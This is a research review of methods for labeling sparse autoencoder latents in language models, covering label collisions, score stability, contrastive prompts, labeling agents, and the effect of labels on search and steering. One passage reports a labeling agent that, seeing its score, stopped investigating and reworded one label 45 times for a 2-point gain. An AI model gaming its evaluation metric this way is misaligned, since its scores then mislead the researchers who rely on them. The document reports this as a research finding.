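Highlighted words can spoil any of these tests by giving the judge an unintended cue. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used intruder trials on a model that predicts protein structures. Each intruder came from another latent, and the researchers replaced its highlights with a pattern from the target latent, but the number of highlights could still differ slightly. Picking the item with the most unusual number of highlights identified the intruder 24.2 percent of the time, compared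 with 20 percent by chance, and the judge picked up the same cue. Leaving out highlights avoids the problem, but the judge then has to find the relevant word itself.

A label can also pass a matching test without being true. Suppose the latent for the names of parties in contracts had the label "documents with numbered clauses". A judge could use it to pick out the contracts, although the latent doesn't respond to numbered clauses. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this argument about a newer method in which one model describes an activation in English and another rebuilds the activation from the description. A successful rebuild shows that the description has enough information to identify the activation, but the description can still be wrong about what the activation does. So a label needs a good detection score as well as a good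 matching score.

That method doesn't guarantee distinctive descriptions either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training compares each rebuilt activation with one target and never with a set of candidates.

### When do two labels mean the same thing?

Counting paraphrases as collisions requires a measure of how similar two labels are, usually the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The threshold is hard to choose because the scale of cosine similarities differs between embedding models.

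A baseline can come from labeling the same latent more than once. If two labels for one latent typically have a cosine of 0.89, then two latents whose labels reach 0.89 have labels as similar as one latent's own labels would be. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured such similarities for latents from two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B:

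| How the labels for one latent differ | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded with the same meaning | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| New random draw of example texts | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| Different explainer | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Texts from a different source | 0.840 | 0.824 |

Labels with little in common also have high cosines. One Apertus latent received labels about titles and headings, the passive voice, and assembly code, depending on the source of the texts, and these labels had an average cosine of 0.814. With this embedding model, the range from unrelated labels to deliberate rewordings therefore covers little more than 0.13. A threshold of 0.8 would treat almost any two labels as paraphrases, and one of 0.95 would miss many deliberate rewordings.

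For Pythia, the cosines between labels drawn separately for the same latent have a standard deviation of 0.036. If they follow a bell curve, roughly five in six relabelings would pass a threshold one standard deviation below the mean, at about 0.856. But van der Ben and colleagues do not report cosines for labels of different latents, so their data do not show how many unrelated pairs would also pass. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, even a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would give each latent 16 false matches. Embeddings are therefore best used to shortlist pairs for a test with texts. Five labels each for a few hundred latents would be enough to set the threshold.

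A language model can also rate similarity directly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 mini to rate how similar a label is to a reference label on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompt includes "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" and "references to music" as an example of a 4, with an instruction to choose 5 if unsure between 4 and 5. Rounding up makes sense for grading a label against a reference, but it would exaggerate the number of collisions. This method also requires one call per pair, and 16,000 latents form 128 million pairs, so it too is practical only for a shortlist.

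Comparing the wording of labels cannot catch those that differ but don't help a reader tell latents apart, such as the two weather labels described earlier. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives a related warning about scoring a label by its similarity to a "correct" one, since many neurons may have no single correct description. Two labels for the same latent can differ widely because each covers a different part of what the latent does.

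### How much do scores change from one draw to the next?

Any test that samples texts can give a different result with a new sample. van der Ben and colleagues measured this variation for four existing scores, including detection and simulation. For each latent, they drew ten texts at random from the 100 that activated it most strongly, had Gemini Flash write a label, and scored the label. They did this five times.

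One latent from Pythia-160M received almost the same label in all five draws. In three of them, the label was "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", and its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Across all five, the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score stayed at 0.65. The wording can't explain these swings, so they must come from the texts or the scoring. A gap between the simulation scores of two latents with the same label is therefore weak evidence that the label fits one of them better.

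To summarize the effect over all latents, van der Ben and colleagues use the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents, rather than from changes in one latent's score from draw to draw. They treat values below 0.5 as poor. When they drew new texts, the ICC for detection was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, and the ICC for simulation was slightly below zero on both. When they kept the texts and only reworded the labels, the ICC was above 0.8 for both detection and simulation.

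The simulation results have an odd pattern, however. These are the average scores over all latents in each draw:

| Model | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

With well over a hundred latents per model, random differences between draws should nearly cancel out in the average. But the averages vary by more than 0.5, and they rise and fall together in two unrelated models. The purity scores show the same pattern. Something about each draw must have affected all latents alike, perhaps a shared random seed that picked the same positions from every latent's list of 100 texts. If so, the very low ICCs for simulation and purity are partly due to how the experiment was set up.

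The detection averages stay between 0.60 and 0.63, so this problem doesn't explain the low ICC for detection. A more likely reason is that the latents' detection scores differ so little (standard deviation about 0.05) that small random changes can reorder them.

Nobody has measured how stable the discrimination score is. It also depends on a sample of texts, so it needs the same check. Five new draws of four pairs per neighbor would take 320 calls per latent and would also provide the 20 pairs per neighbor needed to judge each one separately.

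### Has anyone run the discrimination score?

No one, including McCann, appears to have published results for the discrimination score at any scale. The number of calls required is probably not the reason. At 64 calls per latent, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would take about a million calls, but a random sample of 500 would take only 32,000. Van der Ben and colleagues made about 24,000 calls for their Pythia experiments, which took 24 hours.

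The closest published result is still EleutherAI's test with texts from ten neighbors, in which accuracy fell to roughly chance. That test pooled the neighbors and counted some correct answers as errors. A discrimination run on the same latents would avoid both faults, because it scores each neighbor separately and uses only texts on which exactly one of the two latents fires.

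## Does showing the explainer similar latents make labels more distinctive?

Showing the explainer similar latents probably makes labels more distinctive, but nobody appears to have tested this directly on the latents of a language model. The closest evidence comes from an image model, where showing the explainer similar images that barely activate a latent raised the number of distinct labels from 390 to 529 out of 600. Studies of other ways to sharpen labels have mostly measured how well each label fits its own latent.

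### How much contrast the explainer sees

The standard prompt contains only texts on which the latent fires. The simplest way to add contrast is to include a few random texts on which it doesn't. Take the latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and suppose again that 1 random text in 500 contains "stop". Five random texts then have only a 1 percent chance of including the word. "Stop" would appear in every firing text and almost certainly in none of the others, so "the word stop" would look like a perfect label. A developer of Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source labeling library, suspects that random texts often make latents for a token in a particular context look like latents for the token itself.

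Delphi can instead use hard negatives, which are non-firing texts that resemble the firing ones. According to EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the library's documentation, an embedding model turns the firing and non-firing texts into vectors, and the similarity search tool FAISS finds the non-firing texts whose vectors are closest to those of the firing texts. Delphi's contrastive explainer puts both sets into one prompt, with up to 15 firing and 5 non-firing texts in the documentation's example. This is meant to keep the explainer from naming something that also occurs where the latent doesn't fire. The documentation gives no figures on whether the labels improve.

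Embedding search may not fix the "stop" label. The embedding reflects the meaning of the whole passage, so searching with a text that activates the latent, such as "don't stop taking the tablets", would mostly return other passages about tablets, many without the word "stop". These would show the explainer that the topic doesn't matter, which makes "the word stop" look like an even better label. The explainer needs a sentence about a bus stop, and a search for the same token in other contexts would be a more reliable way to find one.

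Neither random nor similar texts need to have anything to do with another latent. Neighbor-aware prompting shows the explainer evidence about specific latents that resemble the target. In the weather example from earlier, let latent A be the one for forecasts and latent B the one for past damage. A prompt with the neighbor's texts, cut down to two per latent, might read:

> Latent A fires on the marked words in these texts: "«Winds» will reach sixty miles an hour by Friday." "Expect heavy «rain» across the north tonight."
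>
> Latent B fires on the marked words in these texts, and latent A does not: "«Winds» tore the roof off a school on Monday." "Two days of «rain» flooded the cellars."
>
> Write a short label for A that fits its texts but not B's. If you find no consistent difference, write "no difference" and describe what the two sets of texts share.

The explainer can now see that A's texts are about the future, and a good answer would be "weather words in forecasts".

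Labels take up much less space than texts, so a prompt could cover more neighbors by showing only their labels:

> Latent A fires on the marked words in these texts: "«Winds» will reach sixty miles an hour by Friday." "Expect heavy «rain» across the north tonight."
>
> A similar latent already has the label "weather vocabulary, including wind and temperature". Write a short label for A that a reader could not confuse with it.

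This prompt doesn't show the explainer that B fires on past events, because B's label leaves that out. The explainer might write "mentions of storms and rain", which sounds different but doesn't separate the two latents. Adding neighbors' labels to their texts is therefore safer than replacing the texts with labels.

Labels can also collide again if the explainer revises both at once. Suppose A and B both start out as "weather terms". When the explainer relabels each one after seeing the other's old label, it could write "storm and rain vocabulary" both times. Revising one latent at a time avoids this, but the result then depends on the order. The explainer could also label the whole group together:

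> Latent A fires on the marked words in these texts: "«Winds» will reach sixty miles an hour by Friday." "Expect heavy «rain» across the north tonight."
>
> Latent B fires on the marked words in these texts: "«Winds» tore the roof off a school on Monday." "Two days of «rain» flooded the cellars."
>
> Write one short label for each latent, so that someone with both labels could match a new text to the right latent. Use the same label twice if the texts show no consistent difference.

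No published work seems to have tested any of these three prompts. Researchers have used neighbors' texts to score labels, as EleutherAI did in its test with ten neighbors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also scores labels this way, using up to 50 texts per latent on which the target doesn't fire but a latent with a similar decoder direction does. Its explainer never sees those texts. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated labeling fails, uses random non-firing texts instead of neighbors' texts, even for scoring.

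### Similar images and distinct labels

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, came closest to counting collisions before and after adding contrast. They trained an SAE with 30,000 latents on CLIP, a model that places images and text in one embedding space, and took the 200 latents with the highest average activation. For each latent, they showed an explainer that can read images the nine that activate it most strongly, and the explainer proposed three labels of at most four words each.

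In the contrastive version, the explainer also saw a second set of nine images. Each was the closest match, by CLIP embedding, to one of the first nine among images that activate the latent less than its average. The prompt asked for concepts present in all of the first set and absent from the second. For one latent, the first set showed women and the second mostly men, and the new labels consistently mentioned women.

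The 600 labels included 390 distinct strings on average without the similar images and 529 with them. Bouanani and colleagues don't report how many labels had a duplicate, but these counts limit the possible range. If $N$ labels include $k$ distinct strings, the number of labels with a duplicate lies between $N-k+1$ (one large group) and $2(N-k)$ (all in pairs). That gives 35 to 70 percent of labels without the similar images and 12 to 24 percent with them, so exact duplicates became much rarer whatever the sizes of the groups.

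Part of this drop may come from label length, which grew from an average of 10.7 to 13.1 characters, or from the wording of the two prompts, which differed along with the images. More importantly, the count misses labels that express the same idea in different words. The similar images were not chosen to activate any particular latent, and nobody checked whether a label distinguished its latent from another one. The labels did fit their own latents somewhat better. Measured by CLIP embedding, they became 1.0 percent more similar to the activating images and 0.6 percent less similar to the others. Their correlation with the latents' activations also rose significantly for all but one of the explainer models tested, by over 18 percent in the best case.

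Bouanani and colleagues also used contrast in a second way, to choose a label from a fixed list. Let $\phi(x^+)$ be the embedding of an image that strongly activates the latent and $\phi(x^-)$ the embedding of its similar but weakly activating partner, both scaled to length 1. The method, which gives the paper its title, computes

$$v(\gamma) = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

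This subtracts what the two images have in common, and $\gamma$ sets how much is subtracted. The method adds up the results for all pairs, weighting each by the latent's activation, and picks the label whose embedding is closest to the sum.

To score the labels, Bouanani and colleagues had an image generator draw each one and measured how strongly the latent responded, as a share of its maximum. An earlier method without contrast reached 50.4 percent on one SAE and 29.0 percent on a second, while full subtraction ($\gamma = 1$) reached 57.2 and 34.7 percent. One latent that other methods had labeled "spider" or "garden spider" became "spider web", and it did respond to a web with no spider in it.

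The researchers then extended the list with labels from the explainer. The scores on the two SAEs were 59.9 and 35.2 percent when the explainer's prompt had no contrast, and 62.0 and 35.3 percent when it did. Contrast therefore raised the score by 2.1 points on one SAE and barely changed it on the other. These scores, too, measure how well a label fits one latent.

Too much contrast can remove the concept being labeled. For one latent that responded to elephants, the similar images used for contrast showed other animals in the same kind of habitat. Full subtraction removed most of what the animals shared and produced the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. Partial subtraction ($\gamma = 0.5$) produced "African elephant".

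The formula shows why this happens. If the two images have a cosine similarity of $c$, the cosine between the result and the original embedding is

$$\frac{1-\gamma c^2}{\sqrt{1-(2\gamma-\gamma^2)c^2}}$$

In a test on photographs of skin lesions, the average similarity between the two sets of images was 0.96. At that value, the result of half subtraction has a cosine of 0.97 with the original, so its direction barely changes. With full subtraction, the cosine is only 0.28. The correlation between labels and activations was lower with full subtraction (21.6 percent) than with half subtraction (25.3 percent). The most similar negatives could best separate close latents, but subtracting them also leaves the least for the label to describe.

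### Agents that test a label's boundaries

An agent can write its own negatives instead of using ones chosen in advance. It revises a label over several rounds, like Ma and colleagues' tree-based explainer, but it can also test a guess by writing new texts and checking whether the latent fires on them.

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that starts with four guesses about a latent. For each guess, it writes a test text, runs it through the model, and accepts, rejects or revises the guess. Neuronpedia's standard method labeled one latent in a Qwen model as negative contractions with "n't". The agent found that "won't" and "don't" did not activate the latent, and narrowed the label to "can't". Another latent activated on locks in program code, such as those that stop two processes from changing the same data. The agent confirmed that "He turned the lock on the door" did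 not activate it.

Han and colleagues compared the agent with Neuronpedia's method on 120 latents, 10 from each of four layers in three models. Averaged over the twelve layers, latents fired strongly on 59 percent of new texts written from the agent's labels, compared with 30 percent for Neuronpedia's. The correlation between predicted and actual activations rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. GPT-5 wrote the labels for both methods, so the gains come from the procedure rather than a stronger model. Nobody varied the boundary tests alone, so some of the gains may come from the extra guesses and rounds.

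In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a similar agent, which they ran on a 16,000-latent dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. To test a guess, the agent can write texts that should activate the latent, texts that shouldn't, matched pairs in which only the supposed trigger changes, and tricky cases meant to prove the guess wrong. For one latent, it wrote sentences about music videos and found that the latent responded to recorded evidence rather than to "video" in general.

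Despite these tests, the agent's labels scored no higher than Delphi's. On 27 latents, the agent's labels averaged 81.6 percent across three scores, and Delphi's averaged 83.8. Labels from human experts, who could also test texts and steer the model, averaged 67.6. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the latents themselves limit how high labels can score, but their examples suggest that the scores also measured label quality poorly. Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 percent on detection. A human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59 percent, apparently because the longer description was harder for the judge to apply.

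The agent could see its score and learned to optimize for it. On one latent, it stopped investigating and reworded its label 45 times for a gain of 2 points. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several strategies and keeping the highest-scoring label.

The result is weak evidence about whether boundary tests prevent collisions, because detection scores often barely improve when a label becomes more precise. Neither agent chose its tests by looking at other latents. Ruling out door locks makes the code label more precise, but it doesn't distinguish that latent from a neighboring one that also fires on locks in code. An agent could easily check for such neighbors by running each text through the whole dictionary and recording which other latents fire.

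### Explainers that learn from feedback

Two groups have trained models to write labels from a latent's decoder direction. Neither model is given similar latents for comparison, but one group uses a measure it calls semantic collision.

*SAEExplainer* describes a model that first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes six candidate labels for each latent, and another model writes four texts from each candidate. Each candidate's score is the latent's strongest activation on those texts. Further training makes the model more likely to write the highest-scoring label and less likely to write a plausible but lower-scoring one. This training compares two labels for the same latent and doesn't use other latents.

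Showing the explainer similar latents made labels more specific. In one case, the label "references to naval ships and their specifications" became one about the building, commissioning and fate of Royal Navy ships. All of the texts written from the new label strongly activated the latent, compared with none of those written from the original.

To measure collisions, the researchers compared every pair among 2,000 latents from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Within the tenth of pairs with the least similar decoder directions, they counted a pair as a collision if its label embeddings ranked in the most similar tenth of all pairs. The collision rate was 15.9 percent for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7 percent for labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 percent for labels from the trained explainer.

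If the cutoff is set separately for each explainer, as the definition implies, these numbers can't show that collisions fell, because the measure always counts a tenth of all pairs as similar. With 2,000 latents, that is about 200,000 pairs. The trained explainer has about 24,000 fewer similar pairs than the default labels among latents with distant decoder directions, so it must have about 24,000 more among the remaining pairs, which include the closest neighbors. This may be an improvement, since related latents should have related labels, but the total number of similar pairs is unchanged. The fall in average label similarity for distant latents, from 0.475 to 0.383, is better evidence of a real drop, although it also leaves out neighbors.

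One example in *SAEExplainer* involves two latents with similar decoder directions. Neuronpedia labeled one "Phrases indicating possession or ownership" and the other as instances of "have" in various forms. The trained explainer's labels focus on "has" for the first and on "have" and "had" for the second. If these labels are accurate, a reader could use them to tell the latents apart. The paper presents this as an illustration and doesn't test it.

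In a small human test, three people each read labels for 50 latents and, for each label, chose between a text that strongly activates the latent and a similar text that doesn't activate it at all. They were right 62 percent of the time with Neuronpedia's default labels, 81 percent with Claude's and 87 percent with the trained explainer's, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With only 50 latents, the difference between Claude's labels and the trained explainer's could be due to chance. The difference between Claude's labels and the default ones shows that a stronger explainer can make labels considerably more precise without seeing contrasting examples. The test could have measured whether labels distinguish a latent from its neighbors if the second text had been one that activates a neighbor.

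Meng and colleagues also train a model on Neuronpedia's labels, but without the feedback stage. They measure how often a language model judges a new label to agree with Neuronpedia's. The best version agreed on 52 percent of 1,000 latents sampled from the whole dictionary, 56 percent of another 1,000 that had passed a stricter quality filter, and 81 percent of 200 latents with low index numbers. By this measure, the model scores well for reproducing Neuronpedia's label even when two latents share it. Some of the model's labels are nearly identical. For example, it called one latent "lessons learned" and another "lessons", although their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.09.

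Working from decoder directions also limits how well these explainers can distinguish some neighboring latents. Zhang and Wang's two determiner latents have similar decoder directions, so an explainer given only those directions has little evidence that one fires on "the" and the other on "whose". Adding the encoder directions or a few example texts might help.

### How contrast can make labels worse

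A prompt that asks for a difference encourages the explainer to find one, even between duplicate latents. If the explainer happens to see three sports texts for one latent and three cooking texts for the other, it could label one as sports and the other as cooking, even though the difference came from the choice of texts. The sample prompts above therefore allow it to report no difference. A label should also keep added detail only if that detail helps a judge on new texts.

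Contrast can also make a label too narrow. Strong examples often share details that weaker ones lack, and the explainer may use those details to set a latent apart. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that more than 98 percent of a latent's activations lie below the strongest group, and that these weaker activations are much noisier. A contrastive label could therefore separate the strong examples perfectly and still miss many of the texts that activate the latent.

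*SAEExplainer* shows a related trade-off. Its reward depends on the strongest activation among four texts, so a label that names one reliable trigger can score as well as one that covers all the triggers. When the model could choose among more candidates, new texts activated the latents more often, but the labels became worse at describing the latents' effects on the model's output. The researchers attribute this to labels that focus on the triggers and lose some of the broader meaning.

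The choice of neighbors matters as much as the choice of texts. When the prompt shows latent A beside the latent for past damage, the explainer labels A "weather words in forecasts". If the dictionary also has a latent for weather in shipping forecasts, that label fits both, and the explainer can't detect the overlap unless the prompt includes the shipping latent. If the prompt had shown only the shipping latent for comparison, the label might have been "weather on land", which would also fit the damage reports. Showing neighbors from all three lists described earlier makes it less likely that the prompt omits a relevant one. The final label should also make sense on its own, because a reader who sees "weather, unlike the previous latent" won't know what the previous latent was.

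Cost isn't a serious obstacle for simple prompts. The 40 texts in the standard prompt come to 1,280 tokens. Adding five texts from each of eight neighbors would double that, so labeling would cost at most about $400 per million latents instead of $200. Including the eight neighbors' labels, at ten words each, would add only about 100 tokens. Labeling ten latents together takes 12,800 tokens but produces ten labels, so the cost per latent stays the same. Prompt length limits how many latents can be labeled together. The 101 latents labeled "plural nouns" in McCann's collection would need about 129,000 tokens.

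Agents cost far more. Parkhamchuk and Payne spent $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, so labeling a dictionary of 16,384 latents would cost $6,400 to $28,000, compared with about $3 for the standard method. It would make sense to use agents only for latents whose labels still collide after cheaper methods have been tried.

Trained explainers use most of their computing time in training, before they write any labels. In *SAEExplainer*, training the two smaller models took roughly nine to eleven hours on one high-end processor. Training used 15,000 of the 16,384 latents in one dictionary, which leaves few new ones to label, so it is worthwhile only if the explainer also works on other dictionaries. Meng and colleagues found that theirs did, at least for a second dictionary trained on the same layer of the same model.

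### A before-and-after comparison

For language models, no published count seems to show how many labels collide before and after the explainer sees similar latents. McCann didn't generate any labels, and the studies above changed the explainer, the prompt or the training without counting collisions among neighbors. A controlled comparison would label one dictionary several times and change only the contrast:

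| Version | What the explainer sees besides 40 firing texts |
|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing |
| Instruction only | A request to be as specific as possible |
| Random texts | 20 random non-firing texts |
| Similar texts | 20 non-firing texts found by embedding search |
| Neighbors' texts | 20 texts that activate one of four neighbors but not the target |
| Neighbors' texts and labels | The same 20 texts and the four neighbors' standard labels |
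| Whole group | 40 firing texts for each of five similar latents, which it labels together |

The instruction-only version matters because contrastive prompts also tend to ask for specific labels, and that request alone might make labels more distinctive. All versions should use the same explainer, firing texts and length limit. A second standard run with new firing texts would show how much the results vary by chance.

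The 16,000-latent dictionary that Parkhamchuk and Payne used would be a good choice because Delphi already supports it. The explainer should label every latent that fires often enough, since a sample would miss many duplicates. At the prices Paulo and colleagues paid, all eight runs would cost less than $50. For each version, the researcher would count exact duplicates and use embeddings to shortlist likely paraphrases.

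The comparison needs the discrimination score as well as a count of labels. For each of 500 random latents, the researcher would choose eight neighbors, show the explainer four and hold back the other four for testing. With four pairs of texts per neighbor, scoring takes 32,000 judge calls per run, or 256,000 in total. If the change in a latent's score between two versions has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average change has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.009$, so an improvement of three points would be clearly detectable.

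The labels must be scored on texts that were not in the explainer's prompt, or they could score well by matching details of the prompt's examples. Ordinary detection scores on texts where the latent fires, from weakly to strongly, would show whether the new labels had become too narrow.

A researcher could measure how often the explainer invents differences by randomly splitting one latent's firing texts into two sets and presenting them as two latents. Any difference between the two labels would then be false. If the explainer separates these planted duplicates about as often as it separates real neighbors, its new labels are mostly guesses. If the labels become more distinctive only against the four neighbors in the prompt, a reader searching the whole dictionary would gain much less.

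## Do colliding labels harm search and steering, and do sharper labels help?

Colliding labels do little harm in a search that pools all the latents matching a query. They do more harm when someone has to pick one latent to study or steer with. More distinctive labels should make that choice easier, but the closest studies, on text retrieval and steering, don't show that such labels improve either task.

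### Looking up a latent by its label

A reader searches for a latent by typing a phrase such as "coffee culture". The search embeds the phrase and every label, then lists the latents whose labels have the highest cosine similarity to the phrase. Two latents with identical labels tie on every query, whatever the embedding model, so the search has to order them by something irrelevant, such as their index numbers. Labels that paraphrase each other get slightly different scores, but their order depends on how the labels are worded rather than on what the latents do.

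*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) illustrates how crowded search results can be. It lists 157 latents with "coffee" in their labels, taken from the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. There is one SAE for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 33,000 latents each. Fifteen of the labels occur more than once, and these cover 38 latents, or 24 percent. One of them, "references to coffee and coffee-related establishments", occurs in four layers.

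No label on the list occurs twice in the same layer, so knowing the layer would be enough to tell apart latents with identical labels. It would not help with paraphrases in the same layer. Layer 18, for example, has five coffee latents, with labels including "mentions of coffee and related terms" and "references to coffee and coffee-related experiences". The list covers one topic in one model, so the 24 percent figure may not apply elsewhere, but it shows that machine-written labels can repeat word for word.

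When labels are too similar to tell latents apart, a reader can run a short text through the model and the SAE and check which of those latents fire. Layer 27 has one latent labeled "references to coffee and its cultural significance" and another for sentences about coffee experiences and "related cultural practices". Ronge and colleagues found that both fire on "arabica" and "robusta", but only the second fires on "espresso", "latte" and "cappuccino", so any of those three words separates the two.

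Each text splits the tied latents into those that fire and those that don't, so identifying one latent among $n$ takes at least $\log_2 n$ texts, rounded up. Identifying one of the ten latents labeled "she" in McCann's collection would take at least four well-chosen texts, and up to nine if each text rules out only one latent. Testing texts is more work than guessing within the group, which succeeds 33 percent of the time in that collection, but it can identify the right latent unless that latent has a true duplicate.

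### Searching a collection of texts

Labels can also help people find texts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a search for properties that a text has but may not mention, such as an evasive tone. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 latents from the interpretability company Goodfire, and recorded each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the text. For a query, the search finds the latents with the most similar labels. A language model can then remove irrelevant ones and reorder the rest. The score of a text $t$ is a weighted sum,

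$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_i w_i\, a_i(t)$$

where $a_i(t)$ is the strongest activation of latent $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how far the weight is spread beyond the best match. If the weights follow the usual softmax formula, a latent whose label has similarity $s_i$ to the query gets

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Suppose two latents share a label with similarity 0.70, and a third has a different label with similarity 0.65. At $T = 0.01$, the first two get almost 50 percent of the weight each. At $T = 0.2$, they get 36 percent each and the third gets 28 percent. Latents with the same label get equal weights at any temperature, so the search doesn't have to pick one of them.

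This pooling can make a collision harmless. For a query about responses in which a model gets stuck repeating itself, the three best labels were "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop", "Model is stuck in a repetitive generation loop" and one that adds "or failing to generate coherent text". A reader couldn't tell the latents apart by these labels, but all three fit the query. The SAE search returned texts that repeat themselves, such as a recipe that lists the same ingredients twice. A search that compared the query directly with the texts, using OpenAI's embeddings, returned texts about memory and repetition. On this query, the SAE search had an average precision of 0.53, compared with 0.13 for a stronger version of the embedding search that adds example phrases written by a language model.

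Pooling works less well when the query is narrower than the shared label. If a reader searches for contracts that name their parties, the search has to weight the two invented "legal terminology" latents equally, so court opinions with Latin phrases could rank as high as the contracts.

Jiang and colleagues tested the search on six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each. The table gives the average precision over all queries, before a language model reordered the retrieved texts.

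| Texts | Embeddings with example phrases | SAE search | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chat responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| General web and reference text | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The SAE search can therefore compete with ordinary embeddings even though some of its labels are nearly identical. It did poorly at $T = 0.01$, when nearly all the weight goes to the best-matching label. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to labels that are "fine-grained and imprecise". In their tests on Gemma 2 models, retrieval improved with larger dictionaries. Larger dictionaries probably have more near-duplicate labels, so covering more concepts seems to outweigh any harm from the extra collisions.

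Some failures had little to do with collisions. For a query about brief responses, the best label was "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses", which describes the request rather than the answer. The SAE search scored 0.43 on this query, and the embedding search scored 0.66.

Collisions can cause trouble in other kinds of text analysis. Jiang and colleagues searched for surprising correlations in a collection by looking for pairs of latents that fire on the same texts but have dissimilar labels. Requiring dissimilar labels removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", but it would also remove a real discovery if two unrelated latents shared a vague label. When comparing two collections, they had a language model merge up to 200 latents into at most ten distinct findings, partly because the labels overlapped.

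### What relabeling gained

Goodfire had written the original labels from chat conversations. Jiang and colleagues relabeled all the latents, using both chat conversations and the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. For each latent, they gave the explainer ten texts on which the latent fires and ten on which it doesn't. They prompted the explainer for the most specific property that the first ten have and the others lack. With the new labels, retrieval improved on collections that resemble the texts used for relabeling.

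Of these results, this one comes closest to testing whether sharper labels improve search, but it doesn't isolate the effect of distinctiveness. The new labels not only added a contrast between firing and non-firing texts but were also written from different texts than the old ones. Jiang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the match between those texts and the ones being searched. The non-firing texts were also chosen at random, so they would rarely have shown the explainer what separates similar latents.

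Relabeling a latent can help without making its label distinctive. Jiang and colleagues looked for ways in which OpenAI's models had changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. One latent, originally labeled "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena", had become more common in replies to role-play prompts. Its new label described replies that treat objects and settings as if they were alive. The researchers generated 185 new role-play prompts, and a judge confirmed that newer models write such replies more often. The new label described what the latent responds to in role-play replies, which the original, more general label had missed. Nobody compared the new label with the labels of similar latents.

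### Steering with five coffee latents

Steering usually means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. If $h$ is the activation vector and $d$ the decoder direction, the new vector is

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. Positive values promote whatever the direction represents, and negative values suppress it. A person who picks a latent by its label has to hope that the label describes this effect.

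Ronge and colleagues first tested whether the labels of the five coffee latents in layer 18 matched what the latents fire on. For each label, they chose ten words or short phrases that fit it, such as "Merlot" and "Latte" for the label about wine and coffee. They summed each latent's rescaled activations on each set. If the labels separated the latents, each set should have activated its own latent most, but this happened for only two of the five sets. Random matching would get at least two right about a quarter of the time.

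Isolated words were a poor test for at least one of the latents. The one labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" doesn't fire on "coffee" alone. It fires after words such as "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison". Its label mentions coffee but omits this context, which matters more. The low result therefore reflects the choice of test words as well as the similarity of the latents.

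Ronge and colleagues then steered the model with each latent as it continued the opening "My favorite drink is". Without steering, the model named a margarita. The table shows the first drink it named at each steering strength.

| Latent | Label | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9463 | mentions of coffee and related terms | margarita | coffee | coffee | coffee |
| 15276 | references to coffee and coffee-related experiences | margarita | coffee | coffee | coffee |
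| 17350 | references to cafes and coffee culture | margarita | coffee | coffee | coffee |
| 28590 | references to coffee and its cultural significance | margarita | margarita | coffee | a "dark roast" with milk and honey |
| 7546 | references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee | margarita | margarita | cold water | wine |

Three of the latents had nearly the same effect, so someone who wanted the model to talk about coffee could have used any of them. The fourth also worked but needed a higher strength. The fifth never made coffee the favorite drink at these strengths. Its label mentions wine, so an attentive reader might have avoided it. A reader would have found it much harder to predict from the labels that latent 28590 needs a higher strength than latent 15276.

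The table shows only one 70-token continuation per setting. The paper includes two different unsteered continuations of this opening, though both begin with a margarita, so small differences between the outputs may be due to chance. A single opening also can't show whether the three similar latents would differ on other subjects, such as cafés.

### One label in three layers

Three latents in layers 6, 19 and 29 share the label "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues steered the model with each one, using the same opening text.

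| Strength | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | margarita, with coffee mentioned later | margarita | margarita |
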